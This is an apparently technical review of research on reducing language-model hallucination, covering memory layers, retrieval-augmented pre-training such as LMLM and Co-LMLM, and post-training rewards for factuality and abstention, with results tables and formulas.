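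The argument is that ordinary pre-training stops too early for a model to memorize facts precisely. If the loss on a fact is close to zero, the model gives the right tokens nearly all the probability and will reproduce them. Llama 2 7B ended training with an average loss of about 1.75 per token, which corresponds to a probability of 0.17 for the right token. But that average covers all tokens, so it doesn't show how unsure the model was about facts.

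In their main experiment, Li, Consul and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, such as Llama 3, on questions whose answers they had replaced with random 32-character strings. After about 100 passes, the loss was near zero, and answers to unrelated questions had mostly stayed the same. Lamini-1's memory experts reached a similarly low loss. The results show that a model can memorise arbitrary answers without obvious damage to its other abilities, which would be useful for storing a list of product codes.

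It doesn't show that the model stops hallucinating about anything else, and the paper's own sample answers include a counterexample. Two fine-tuned Llama models were asked whether men and women have the same number of ribs, a question that was not in their training data. Most men and women do, but the model that had memorised random strings answered that men have "2.3 to 3.4 more ribs" and attributed this to a study in the *Journal of Anatomy*. The model that had memorised true answers said that men have 14 ribs and women have 12, and also cited a source.

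Li, Consul and colleagues object to testing on held-out facts. They rightly say that such a test can't measure recall, because no model could guess a random product code it has never seen. But users will also ask about products that are not in the catalogue, and testing such questions would show whether the model abstains or invents a code. The paper gives no hallucination rate for questions outside the training data. More memorisation could even increase hallucination on these questions, since Zucchet and colleagues found that their model became overconfident about unfamiliar people as it began to recall familiar ones.

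Another obstacle is the computation needed for 100 passes. Li, Consul and colleagues estimate that training a 400-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way would occupy 350,000 processors for about three months. Memory experts should reduce the computation because training changes only the selected weights, but the researchers don't measure by how much. Elsewhere they describe the result more modestly, as removing "specific targeted hallucinations through additional training".

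### False answers and abstentions

Published tests of Meta's memory layers and Engram report accuracy or similar measures of correct answers. Berges and colleagues mention reducing hallucinations only as a hope for future work. If the matched 27-billion-parameter models always answered, Engram cut the error rate on PopQA only from 80.8% to 80.6%.

Neither design has a built-in way to signal that a fact is missing. A search of an outside database can return no match, but a memory layer always picks the $k$ best-matching rows and gives them weights that add up to one. Engram's hash functions always point to some row, even for an invented name. A closed gate could be used as a warning, but the gate in V4.1-Flash opens widest for rare names, and an invented name may look like a rare one.

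DeepSeek's earlier models, which have no Engram, illustrate how recall and errors can move separately. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that V4-Pro knew more than V4-Flash but that both almost always answered when they didn't know. In July, Artificial Analysis tested an update to V4-Flash with the same number of parameters. The published AA-Omniscience scores imply these shares of all questions:

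| Model | Right answers | Errors | Other, mostly abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, April | 37% | 60% | 3% |
| V4-Flash, July | 37% | 53% | 10% |
| V4-Pro, April | 43% | 53% | 3% |

The updated V4-Flash made as few errors as V4-Pro without knowing any more than before.

The finished V4.1-Flash scores 45 on a general index that includes AA-Omniscience, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. That score doesn't isolate Engram's effect on the error rate, because it combines ten evaluations and also reflects post-training. Cheng and colleagues' two matched base models would allow a much better test. Researchers could repeatedly ask both models the same questions about real and invented subjects, then compare how consistent their false answers are. If Engram made the model consistently name the same wrong author for an invented book, it would be harder to use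 the model's confidence to decide when it should abstain, even if its recall had improved.

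## Pre-training a model to consult an external source

An outside database, unlike a lookup table inside a network, can return no match, which gives a system a reason to abstain. Researchers at Cornell University pre-trained small models to look facts up in such a database instead of memorising them. In one model, this raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 14.0% to 31.9%. However, the database and the tests both came from Wikipedia, and the models never learned what to do when a lookup failed.

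### Retrieval before and after training

The simplest way to use retrieval is to add it to a trained model. This requires no further training, and an operator can update the searchable collection at any time. But the model has memorised many facts, and probably some errors. When the retrieved passages are unhelpful or contradict what it has memorised, it may answer from memory.

Building retrieval into pre-training gives a model practice in using the text it retrieves. REALM, from 2020, was one of the first models trained this way. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how REALM's developers trained the search system together with a model that fills in hidden words. REALM retrieves text only once for each question, which suits short answers better than long ones.

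RETRO, from 2022, searches for related passages once every 64 tokens as it writes, so a text of 1,024 tokens involves about 16 searches. *Memory³* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) summarises the design. A small two-layer network turns the passages into vectors, which several layers of the main model then use through cross-attention. This works like ordinary attention, except that the keys and values come from the retrieved passages, while the queries still come from the text that the model is writing. If that text is "The Nile is long. It flows", and the search has found a passage about rivers that flow north, the position of "flows" can put weight on "north" in that passage. Each search can only use text that already exists, so the results help the model predict the next chunk of 64 tokens. Researchers call this method chunked cross-attention.

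With a large enough collection of text to search, RETRO matched larger models without retrieval. A later project, RETRO++, reproduced the design with up to 9.5 billion parameters. But RETRO's training loss still includes the tokens of every fact, so training pushes the model as strongly as before to memorise any fact that the search misses.

### Storing text as keys and values

RETRO has to process a passage again each time the passage is retrieved. Memory³, a model by Yang and colleagues, does most of this processing in advance. It converts a text collection into attention keys and values, stores a sparse selection of them, and feeds the relevant ones directly into its attention layers as it generates text.

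The case for this design rests on cost. If the model will use a piece of knowledge $n$ times, storing it in a given format costs

$$\text{cost}_{\text{write}} + n \cdot \text{cost}_{\text{read}}$$

in computation. Plain text costs nothing to write but is expensive to read, because the model processes it from scratch at every use. Parameters are cheap to read but expensive to write, because writing them means training. Stored keys and values fall in between. They are cheaper than plain text when

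$$n > \frac{\text{cost}_{\text{write}}(\text{keys and values})}{\text{cost}_{\text{read}}(\text{text}) - \text{cost}_{\text{read}}(\text{keys and values})}$$

For Memory³, this break-even point is about 0.5 uses, and storing knowledge in parameters takes less compute only after about 13,400 uses. By this calculation, a developer should train a model to memorise only knowledge it will use very often. The 13,400 figure relies on a minimum estimate of the compute needed to store knowledge in parameters, so the real figure may be higher. The formula also leaves out storage space, which would be enormous if Memory³ kept all the keys and values.

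Yang and colleagues trained a model with 2.4 billion parameters from scratch. They report that it beat larger models on general benchmarks, hallucinated less, and ran faster than systems that add text to the prompt. They say factuality improved because stored keys and values preserve details that a model loses when it compresses text into its parameters. They caution that their results may not be comparable with those of the best models. The larger models were also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stored memory contributed.

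### Turning facts into lookups

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell (2025) went further in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Their method, LMLM, changes the loss so that training does little to reward memorising facts. The published version (2026) replaces "Large" in the title with "Limited", which better describes the aim.

The team first had to find the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text:

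1. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small set of documents. Before each fact, it inserted a lookup call with an entity, a relation and the value that the database should return.
2. A deliberately undertrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters measured how predictable each call was, and the team discarded the least predictable 10%. GPT-4o could see the whole passage, so some of its calls relied on information that came later in the text. A model that reads from left to right could not learn to make those calls.
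3. Another 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from the remaining examples and annotated the whole corpus.

This produced 54.6 million fact triples, or about one for every 55 tokens of text. They contain 9.5 million different entities and 8.5 million different relations. There can't be that many kinds of fact, so the annotator must often have used different names for the same relation. A model that looks up "Date of Birth" may therefore need an entry filed under "Birth Date".

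When the model writes a lookup call, the software turns the entity and relation into a vector and finds the most similar entry in the database, so the call doesn't have to match an entry exactly. If the similarity is at least 0.6, the software inserts that entry's value into the text, and the model continues from there.

### What the model learns from the Napoleon sentence

The team's example is "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." After annotation, the date appears twice, once as the value from the database and once in the original sentence:

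| Part of the sequence | Text | Counts in the loss? | What the model can predict it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Napoleon was born on | Yes | Ordinary language patterns |
| Marker that starts the lookup | | Yes | A fact comes next |
| Entity | Napoleon | Yes | The name earlier in the sentence |
| Separator | | Yes | The fixed format |
| Relation | Birth Date | Yes | The words "was born on" |
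| Marker that requests the value | | Yes | The fixed format |
| Returned value | August 15, 1769 | No | – |
| Marker that ends the lookup | | No | – |
| Original text | August 15, 1769. | Yes | The value just returned |

The loss still includes the date in the original sentence, but the model can copy that date from the returned value. Excluding the returned value from the loss removes the only place where the model would have to produce the date from memory.

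Suppose the date is one token and an ordinary model gives it a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.91. An LMLM might give the start of the lookup a probability of 0.80, the entity 0.95, the relation 0.90 and the copied date 0.95, for a total loss of 0.43. It can also learn to predict these four tokens from other people's biographies, because "was born on" nearly always calls for a birth date, while the date itself follows no such pattern. LMLM thus replaces an arbitrary fact, which a base model will often get wrong according to the singleton bound, with a query that the model can work out from the context.

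### Results for the 382-million-parameter model

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained ordinary models on the same Wikipedia text with the same designs and settings. The comparison is nearly matched, but the lookup calls make the training text longer and the database adds a lot of storage. They tested the models on FActScore biographies, PopQA questions about rarely viewed subjects, and T-REx, a set of 11,615 statements that are each missing a final fact. For example, "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" should continue with "actor". An answer counts as correct if the right word is among the first five.

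| Model | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA, rare subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| LMLM with the database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

The LMLM achieved a higher FActScore without writing less. Its biographies contained 33.7 claims on average, compared with 32.4 for the ordinary model's. Without FActScore's penalty for short answers, these figures imply that about 11 claims per LMLM biography were supported and 23 were not, compared with 5 and 27 for the ordinary model. About two-thirds of the LMLM's claims therefore still lacked support.

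The gain is largest on PopQA, which is consistent with lookups helping most with facts that small models fail to memorise. The published scores count only right answers, so they don't show how often the LMLM abstained.

The test conditions helped the model use its database. On T-REx, the software forced a lookup at the missing word. On FActScore, it added 5 to the score of the marker that starts a lookup, which made the marker about 148 times more likely relative to any other token. The results therefore show what lookups can achieve but don't measure how reliably the model starts them by itself.

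Switching off the database lowered the LMLM's T-REx score to 38.5, well below the ordinary model's 52.0, so the LMLM evidently memorised fewer facts. It still memorised some, although some T-REx answers are easy to guess. The FActScore result is less informative because the ordinary model had memorised so little that it scored only 14.0. In two smaller models, the LMLM scored higher without its database than the ordinary model.

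The team also tested whether putting only some facts in the database would work better. They ranked facts by how much a lookup reduced the loss, then left the least useful lookups out of the training text. More lookups consistently gave better predictions and a higher FActScore, without harming general language ability. At least for facts that fit a triple, the small models gained nothing from memorising the easy facts instead of looking them up.

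### Comparison with ordinary retrieval

A developer could instead give an ordinary model a search engine. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a keyword search that added four Wikipedia passages to each prompt. The published comparison uses GPT-2 models with 355 million parameters, but the model with retrieval is OpenAI's original GPT-2 rather than the matched model trained on Wikipedia. The 2025 version of the paper labels the model with retrieval "Standard", a name used elsewhere for the matched models, but the scores are those of OpenAI's model.

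| Model | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA, rare subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 with retrieval | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
| Matched GPT-2 without retrieval | 14.4 | 44.9 | 21.4 |
| LMLM | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

Ordinary retrieval beat the LMLM by 17 points on T-REx, even though it was added to a model that scored 16.5 points below the matched one. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the test's statements coming word for word from Wikipedia, which means a keyword search almost always finds the right passage. The LMLM did better than retrieval on the other two tests, but the size of its lead is uncertain because there are no results for the matched model with retrieval.

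### When a lookup fails

The three tests and the database all rely on facts from Wikipedia, so the tests mostly measure whether a model can find a fact that the database contains. Users will also ask about people and products missing from the database, and a database could do most to prevent false answers to those questions. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often their models abstain and how often they invent an answer when asked about such subjects.

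Zhao and colleagues point out that a failed lookup is easy to detect. In the biography test, the software inserted the word "unknown" when nothing in the database was similar enough. But the training text contained no failed lookups, so the model never learned to follow "unknown" with an admission of ignorance. On T-REx, it went back to ordinary generation, guessing from its parameters. A developer could add failed lookups to the training text, each followed by an abstention. Zhao and colleagues leave this for future work.

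Approximate matching makes it harder to detect a missing fact. A question about an invented councillor could match a real person with a similar name, and the model would then copy that person's birthday. When the team allowed only queries that exist in the database, the FActScore fell from 31.9 to 23.5. This restriction would also eliminate the failed lookups that show a name is missing.

A lookup can also succeed but return the wrong kind of answer. In a sample biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-parameter LMLM queried the database for the year he joined a club, and the database returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale". The model then wrote "2013", which did not come from the database. Still, the LMLM correctly described Itakura as a footballer, whereas the ordinary model described "Ko Itakura" as a pop album.

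The database can also contain false entries, either because the annotator misread a sentence or because the original text was wrong. Wikipedia is fairly reliable, but a database built from the wider web would also contain common misconceptions, and a model trained to copy from it would repeat them. The advantage over storing facts in the model's parameters is that an operator can find the entry that caused an error.

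Many facts, such as an explanation of why a war began or a finding that holds only for some patients, don't fit into a triple of entity, relation and value. Zhao and colleagues considered storing questions and answers instead, but worried that the annotator would invent some of them.

### Editing and deleting facts

To correct a fact in an ordinary model, a developer has to retrain the model or add a correction to the prompt. With an LMLM, an operator can change the database entry, and the next lookup will return the new value. This is particularly useful for facts that go out of date, such as who holds an office. However, the operator has to find every copy of the fact, since the database may store it under several relation names.

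Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The model must forget 5% of this material without losing other knowledge. They adapted a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to use lookups, then deleted the relevant entries. Its answers about the deleted authors were statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that had never trained on them, and its performance on other questions did not fall. NPO, a method that fine-tunes a model away from unwanted answers, damaged the model's knowledge of the remaining authors.

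This was a favourable test, because GPT-4o had annotated all the material and the team assumed that the database covered every fact about the authors. In a real corpus, the annotator will miss some facts, and deleting database entries can't remove what the model has memorised from unmarked text. Even successful forgetting doesn't ensure abstention, because the standard for success is a model that was never trained on text about the deleted authors, and such a model may well invent answers about them.

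### Searching with a vector instead of a triple

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer version from the same group, stores phrases taken directly from the text, so facts no longer have to fit a triple. When the model reaches a fact, it produces a single marker. The software uses the model's final vector at that marker as the search query, finds the most similar vector in the database and inserts the phrase stored with it. Lookups are faster because the model doesn't have to write out a query. Preparing a query took 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 28.6 for a version that wrote its queries as questions.

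The vectors have to reflect which fact is missing. For training, a small model writes a question for every marked phrase, such as "When was Napoleon born?" A second loss then makes the vector at the marker, $f_i$, more similar to the vector of its own question, $q_i$, than to those of other questions in the same batch:

$$-\ln \frac{e^{f_i \cdot q_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{f_i \cdot q_k/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.07, which magnifies small differences in similarity. If there were only two questions, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, the first would get a probability of 98.6%. Two passages that call for the same fact should then get similar vectors, because both resemble the same question. As in the original LMLM, the returned phrase doesn't count toward the next-token loss.

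Only 76% of 790 annotations had a correct phrase, question and answer when the AI model Claude Opus 5 graded them. However, the tool that marks phrases only selects words from the original document, so it can't produce a phrase that isn't there.

Feldman and colleagues trained models with up to 360 million parameters, the largest of them on 90 billion tokens of web text. The factual tests used a database of about 240 million phrases from Wikipedia. They also provide the comparison that the earlier work lacked, because the ordinary model below trained on the same web text as Co-LMLM and used the same retrieval system:

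| Model, 360 million parameters | TriviaQA | PopQA, rare subjects | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary with retrieval | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with retrieval | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Ordinary retrieval did better than Co-LMLM on TriviaQA and T-REx, while Co-LMLM did better on rare subjects and on SimpleQA Verified. Combining the two gave the best result on every test. A team that can't afford to pre-train a model can therefore get much of the benefit from retrieval alone, especially since the retrieval tested here was only a simple keyword search. Co-LMLM and the ordinary model had almost the same average score on general language tests, at 55.1 and 55.0.

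Feldman and colleagues note that Co-LMLM's score of 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified is in line with GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But the benchmark is meant to test memory, and Co-LMLM could consult a database. The comparison also counts only correct answers, which disadvantages models that abstain when unsure.

The new study also casts some doubt on how large the original LMLM's gains were. Feldman and colleagues rebuilt LMLM with better annotation and trained it on Wikipedia. At 360 million parameters, it scored 47.4 on T-REx, only 1.1 points above a matched ordinary model, compared with a gain of 6.1 in the original study. On rare PopQA subjects it scored 26.6, compared with the original's 50.8. The T-REx gain may be smaller partly because the new study let the model decide when to look something up. The PopQA gap is harder to explain. The rebuilt LMLM still more than doubled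 the ordinary model's FActScore, from 10.0 to 22.9.

Co-LMLM is also weak at deciding when to search. Forcing a lookup before every answer raised its TriviaQA score from 36.9 to 43.3 and its SimpleQA Verified score from 21.7 to 27.6. On PopQA, forcing a lookup corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong.

Most of Co-LMLM's remaining errors came from the search. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, the model got 45 wrong. The search returned the wrong phrase in 32 of these cases, and the model never queried for the right fact in 12. In the other case, it received the right answer but didn't use it. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, it retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then described a photographic magazine. When no stored phrase is similar enough, Co-LMLM goes back to ordinary generation and still guesses.

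These models need far more storage than their parameter counts suggest. The largest Co-LMLM database, which includes web text, has 2.2 billion entries. Its compressed search vectors alone, at 96 bytes each, take up about 211 gigabytes, while the model's parameters take up less than one. Neither Cornell study pre-trained a model with more than 400 million parameters, so it is unknown how much lookups would help a large model that has already memorised most of the facts in Wikipedia.

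A company that already has a reliable database may not need to annotate a corpus. *KARLA* (2026) describes a method that generates the training examples from the database.

### Dividing text between training and retrieval

Developers with a fixed amount of text also must decide how much to use for training and how much to keep for retrieval. Singh and colleagues studied this choice by training models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then added an ordinary search system and varied the amount of text it could search. The models did not learn to use retrieval during pre-training, so the results are about how to divide the data, not about methods like LMLM.

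They summarise the loss on the right answer with a formula:

$$L = P(N,D) - C\left(\frac{N}{10^9}\right)^{-\delta}\left(\frac{D/N}{10}\right)^{-\zeta}\ln\left(1+\eta\,\frac{R}{10^9}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $R$ the number of searchable tokens. $P(N,D)$ is the loss without retrieval, and everything after it is the benefit of retrieval. The constants vary from test to test. On seven of the nine tests, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were positive, which means retrieval reduced the loss most for small models with little training. On SimpleQA, $\delta$ was 0.814, so a model one-tenth the size would benefit about 6.5 times as much if both had the same number of training tokens per parameter.

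Accuracy showed the opposite pattern. On most of the multiple-choice tests, retrieval added more correct answers for larger and better-trained models. One possible reason is that a retrieved passage makes several answers on its topic more likely, and a small model can't identify which one the passage supports. For a developer who wants fewer false answers, the accuracy results are more relevant.

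Whether an extra token was better used for training or as searchable text depended on how much the model had already been trained. Below about five training tokens per parameter, searchable text was a poor substitute for more training. Above that, each searchable token could replace several training tokens. Current models are far past this point. LLaMA-3-8B, for example, was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. But the total benefit of searchable text shrinks as models grow, and it had largely levelled off at 3 billion parameters. The comparison counts only tokens, so it leaves out the computation needed to run a search for every question.

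Developers may be able to use the same document for both training and search. Singh and colleagues also let models search text that they had already trained on. For models with 728 million parameters or more, this provided 72% to 92% of the benefit of searching new text. This result fits Hron and colleagues' finding that a model can fail to recall facts from its training data.

A small collection provided most of the measured benefit. A collection with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain. With the fitted value of $\eta$, going from 1 billion to 20 billion searchable tokens increases the benefit by only about 22%.

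This result probably doesn't apply to rare facts. A billion tokens of randomly chosen web text will lack most councillors' birthdays, so some of the gain must come from related passages that don't contain the answer. Feldman and colleagues found that coverage mattered for Co-LMLM, which predicted web pages poorly with a database built only from Wikipedia and substantially better when they added phrases from the web.

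## Fact-checking in later training and its effect on earlier gains

Later training can sharply reduce false statements without teaching a model new facts. In one case, rewarding an 8-billion-parameter model for error-free answers cut its errors on PopQA from 71% of questions to 27%, mostly by making it abstain. Other kinds of later training almost eliminate abstention. An improvement in a base model may therefore not carry over to the finished assistant, and few studies have checked whether it does.

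### Turning a fact-check into preferences

External verification means checking a model's text against a source outside the model. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used it to train models on long answers without any human labels:

1. A model writes several answers to the same request, such as ten short biographies of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into small claims, such as that Ma was born in 1951 and that his birthplace is Paris.
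3. A small model trained for fact-checking compares each claim with Wikipedia. The answer's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. Ma was born in Paris in 1955, so these two claims would score 50%.
4. The software pairs up the answers, and DPO trains the model to prefer the one with the higher score. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs.

A second version needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and a base model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of those 20 answers that match the most common one. This works only if the answers the base model gives more often are more likely to be right, so it depends on calibration from pre-training.

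The average numbers of claims per answer for Llama 2 7B were:

| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: false | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia preferences | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Confidence preferences | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Official chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Chat version with Wikipedia preferences | 19.9 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 5.3 |

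Checking against Wikipedia reduced false claims and added correct ones. The confidence-based method removed about as many false claims from biographies but also lost some correct ones. The gains were much smaller for the chat model, whose false claims fell by 37% in biographies and 5% in medical answers, possibly because the answers in the training pairs came from Llama 1, which writes differently from a chat model.

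Tian and colleagues used the same automatic score to guide the training and measure most of the results, but they also had people check some answers. These people rated 58% of the claims in Llama 1's biographies correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 85% after training on the Wikipedia preferences, so the improvement was not limited to the automatic score. However, every person and illness in the test had a Wikipedia page, so the results are weak evidence about obscure subjects. The answers also became less conversational, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

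### Rewarding checked claims

The pairs in this method are fixed before training. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, so the checker can respond to its latest errors. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a method called GRPO. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

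A reward for accuracy alone invites the model to write a single safe claim. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore designed a reward with three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{preferred to the original model's answer}]$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number that web searches support. The first term is close to the share of correct claims, but the extra 1 slightly favours longer answers. For example, one correct claim scores 0.50 and 50 correct claims score 0.98. The second term rewards detail. The third equals $\mu$ if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model, which discourages irrelevant answers.

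They trained models with different combinations of these terms and tested them on six sets of prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons with the original model that GPT-4o decided in the new model's favour:

| Reward | Correct share of claims | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
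| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the most accurate claims had the lowest win rate, because it added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked about Leon Wildes, a model described him as an immigration attorney and then listed many facts about immigration law. The relevance term largely prevented this. The main model doesn't use the detail term (its weight $\lambda$ is zero).

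DPO reached 67.8% accuracy, almost the same as the main model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Online training's advantage here was therefore in answer quality rather than accuracy. More than half of the main model's claims in biographies were still unsupported. Training and evaluation used different models to check claims but followed the same procedure, and nobody checked the results by hand.

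### All-or-nothing rewards and abstention

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A verifier checks the whole answer against retrieved web pages and gives a reward of 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. An answer that admits ignorance also receives 1, because it contradicts nothing.

They trained Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training, and tested it on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The published error rates and accuracy figures imply these shares of all questions:

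| | Right answers | Errors | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

On PopQA, the model scores higher after training than before if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.05 points. When the prompt required an answer to every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. The reward changed which questions the model answered without adding to its factual knowledge.

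In long answers, the model mostly dropped false claims. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The evaluation used a different judge model, which makes this result more convincing.

It may seem surprising that the model still answers anything. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns $a$. Answering then pays on average only if the chance of being right is above $a$. With $a = 1$, abstaining is never worse than answering. What preserves right answers is a penalty for departing from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model is

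$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward. When $\beta$ is small, errors lose almost all their probability, while right answers and abstentions keep their original proportions. If the original model is right 30% of the time on a question, wrong 65% and abstains 5%, the best model is right 86% of the time and abstains 14%. If the original is never right, the best model always abstains. This ideal assumes that training covers the question. On a new question, the model has to judge from its own uncertainty whether it knows the answer.

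The formula also shows that the method depends on earlier training, because it can only increase the probability of abstentions that the model already produces. GRPO learns from differences within a group of answers, so if all of them are wrong, they all receive a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that abstains 1% of the time would abstain at least once in only about 8% of groups of eight. A base model that had learned to predict [IDK] might therefore benefit more from this reward, though no published experiment combines the two.

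The reward favours short answers because each extra claim is another chance to fail. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, a one-claim answer passes 90% of the time and a 20-claim answer only 12%. In one experiment with a weak penalty for departing from the original model, the answers became brief and uninformative. Chen, Asai and colleagues planned to stop training if any general test score fell by more than 10%, so the stable scores they report partly reflect when they stopped.

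The other weakness concerns rare facts. The verifier checks only for contradictions, so an invented birthday passes if none of the retrieved pages gives the real one. The team also discarded prompts for which it found fewer than three web pages, which probably removed many obscure subjects from the training data.

Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their own reward lowered a general score for chat answers from 54.7 to 53.9, while rewarding the share of supported claims lowered it to 42.2. But that baseline, as they describe it, lacks the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary, so the comparison doesn't settle which reward is better. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both methods as baselines for a newer one.

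*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes a reward that scores each sentence of a model's reasoning: 1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence doesn't settle it, and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an answer for avoiding false claims and for including facts that the base model has expressed and a check has confirmed. Preparing the list of these facts in advance avoids searches during training. Under this reward, a base model that knew more would also have more to gain in post-training.

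### How later training can undo earlier gains

Fine-tuning a model on a councillor's birthday that it never learned in pre-training still makes it more likely to answer such questions with a confident date. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues examined this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite that paper among the evidence that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may increase hallucination, and recommend training on answers the model has written itself. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also damage a model's knowledge of facts it did learn.

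Training a model for general quality can also increase errors. In one comparison, Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using a judge model's ratings of the overall quality of answers, on a scale from 0 to 10. This raised the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. The ratings depended more on detail than on accuracy. When the researchers corrected the factual error in a sample answer, its rating rose by only 0.1.

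Reinforcement learning can spoil calibration too, which OpenAI observed in GPT-4 and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports for some other models. A simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose that among questions a model can't tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. But if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that gives A with probability $p$ earns on average

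$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

This is highest at $p = 1$, so the reward pushes the model to give A every time. Asking the question repeatedly would then no longer reveal the model's uncertainty. A penalty for departing from the original model limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

Two models trained for long reasoning made a smaller percentage of correct claims than related models on Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' six sets of prompts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.7% and DeepSeek-V3 55.0%, while QwQ-32B scored 38.3% and Qwen2.5-32B 51.4%. QwQ still wrote a larger number of correct claims than Qwen, but R1 wrote fewer than V3. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning focused on mathematics and code caused the lower percentages, but they did not test this. Because R1 and V3 come from the same base model, the ten-point difference between them must have arisen after pre-training,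 and it is as large as many of the gains reported for changes to pre-training.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied how reinforcement learning that rewards only correct solutions affects abstention. They trained four models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, all solvable. The reward for abstaining, $a$, was zero, so guessing was always at least as good as saying "I don't know". The models' tendency to refuse unanswerable questions fell by more than 80% in some cases.

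They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned a point. OpenAI's o3-mini created these versions, for example by deleting a necessary condition. One problem about consecutive numbers starting with 1 had no single solution once the starting number was removed, but a model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

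The table gives results after ordinary training and after training with the unanswerable problems. SelfAware contains questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and AMC23 contains solvable competition problems.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
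| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

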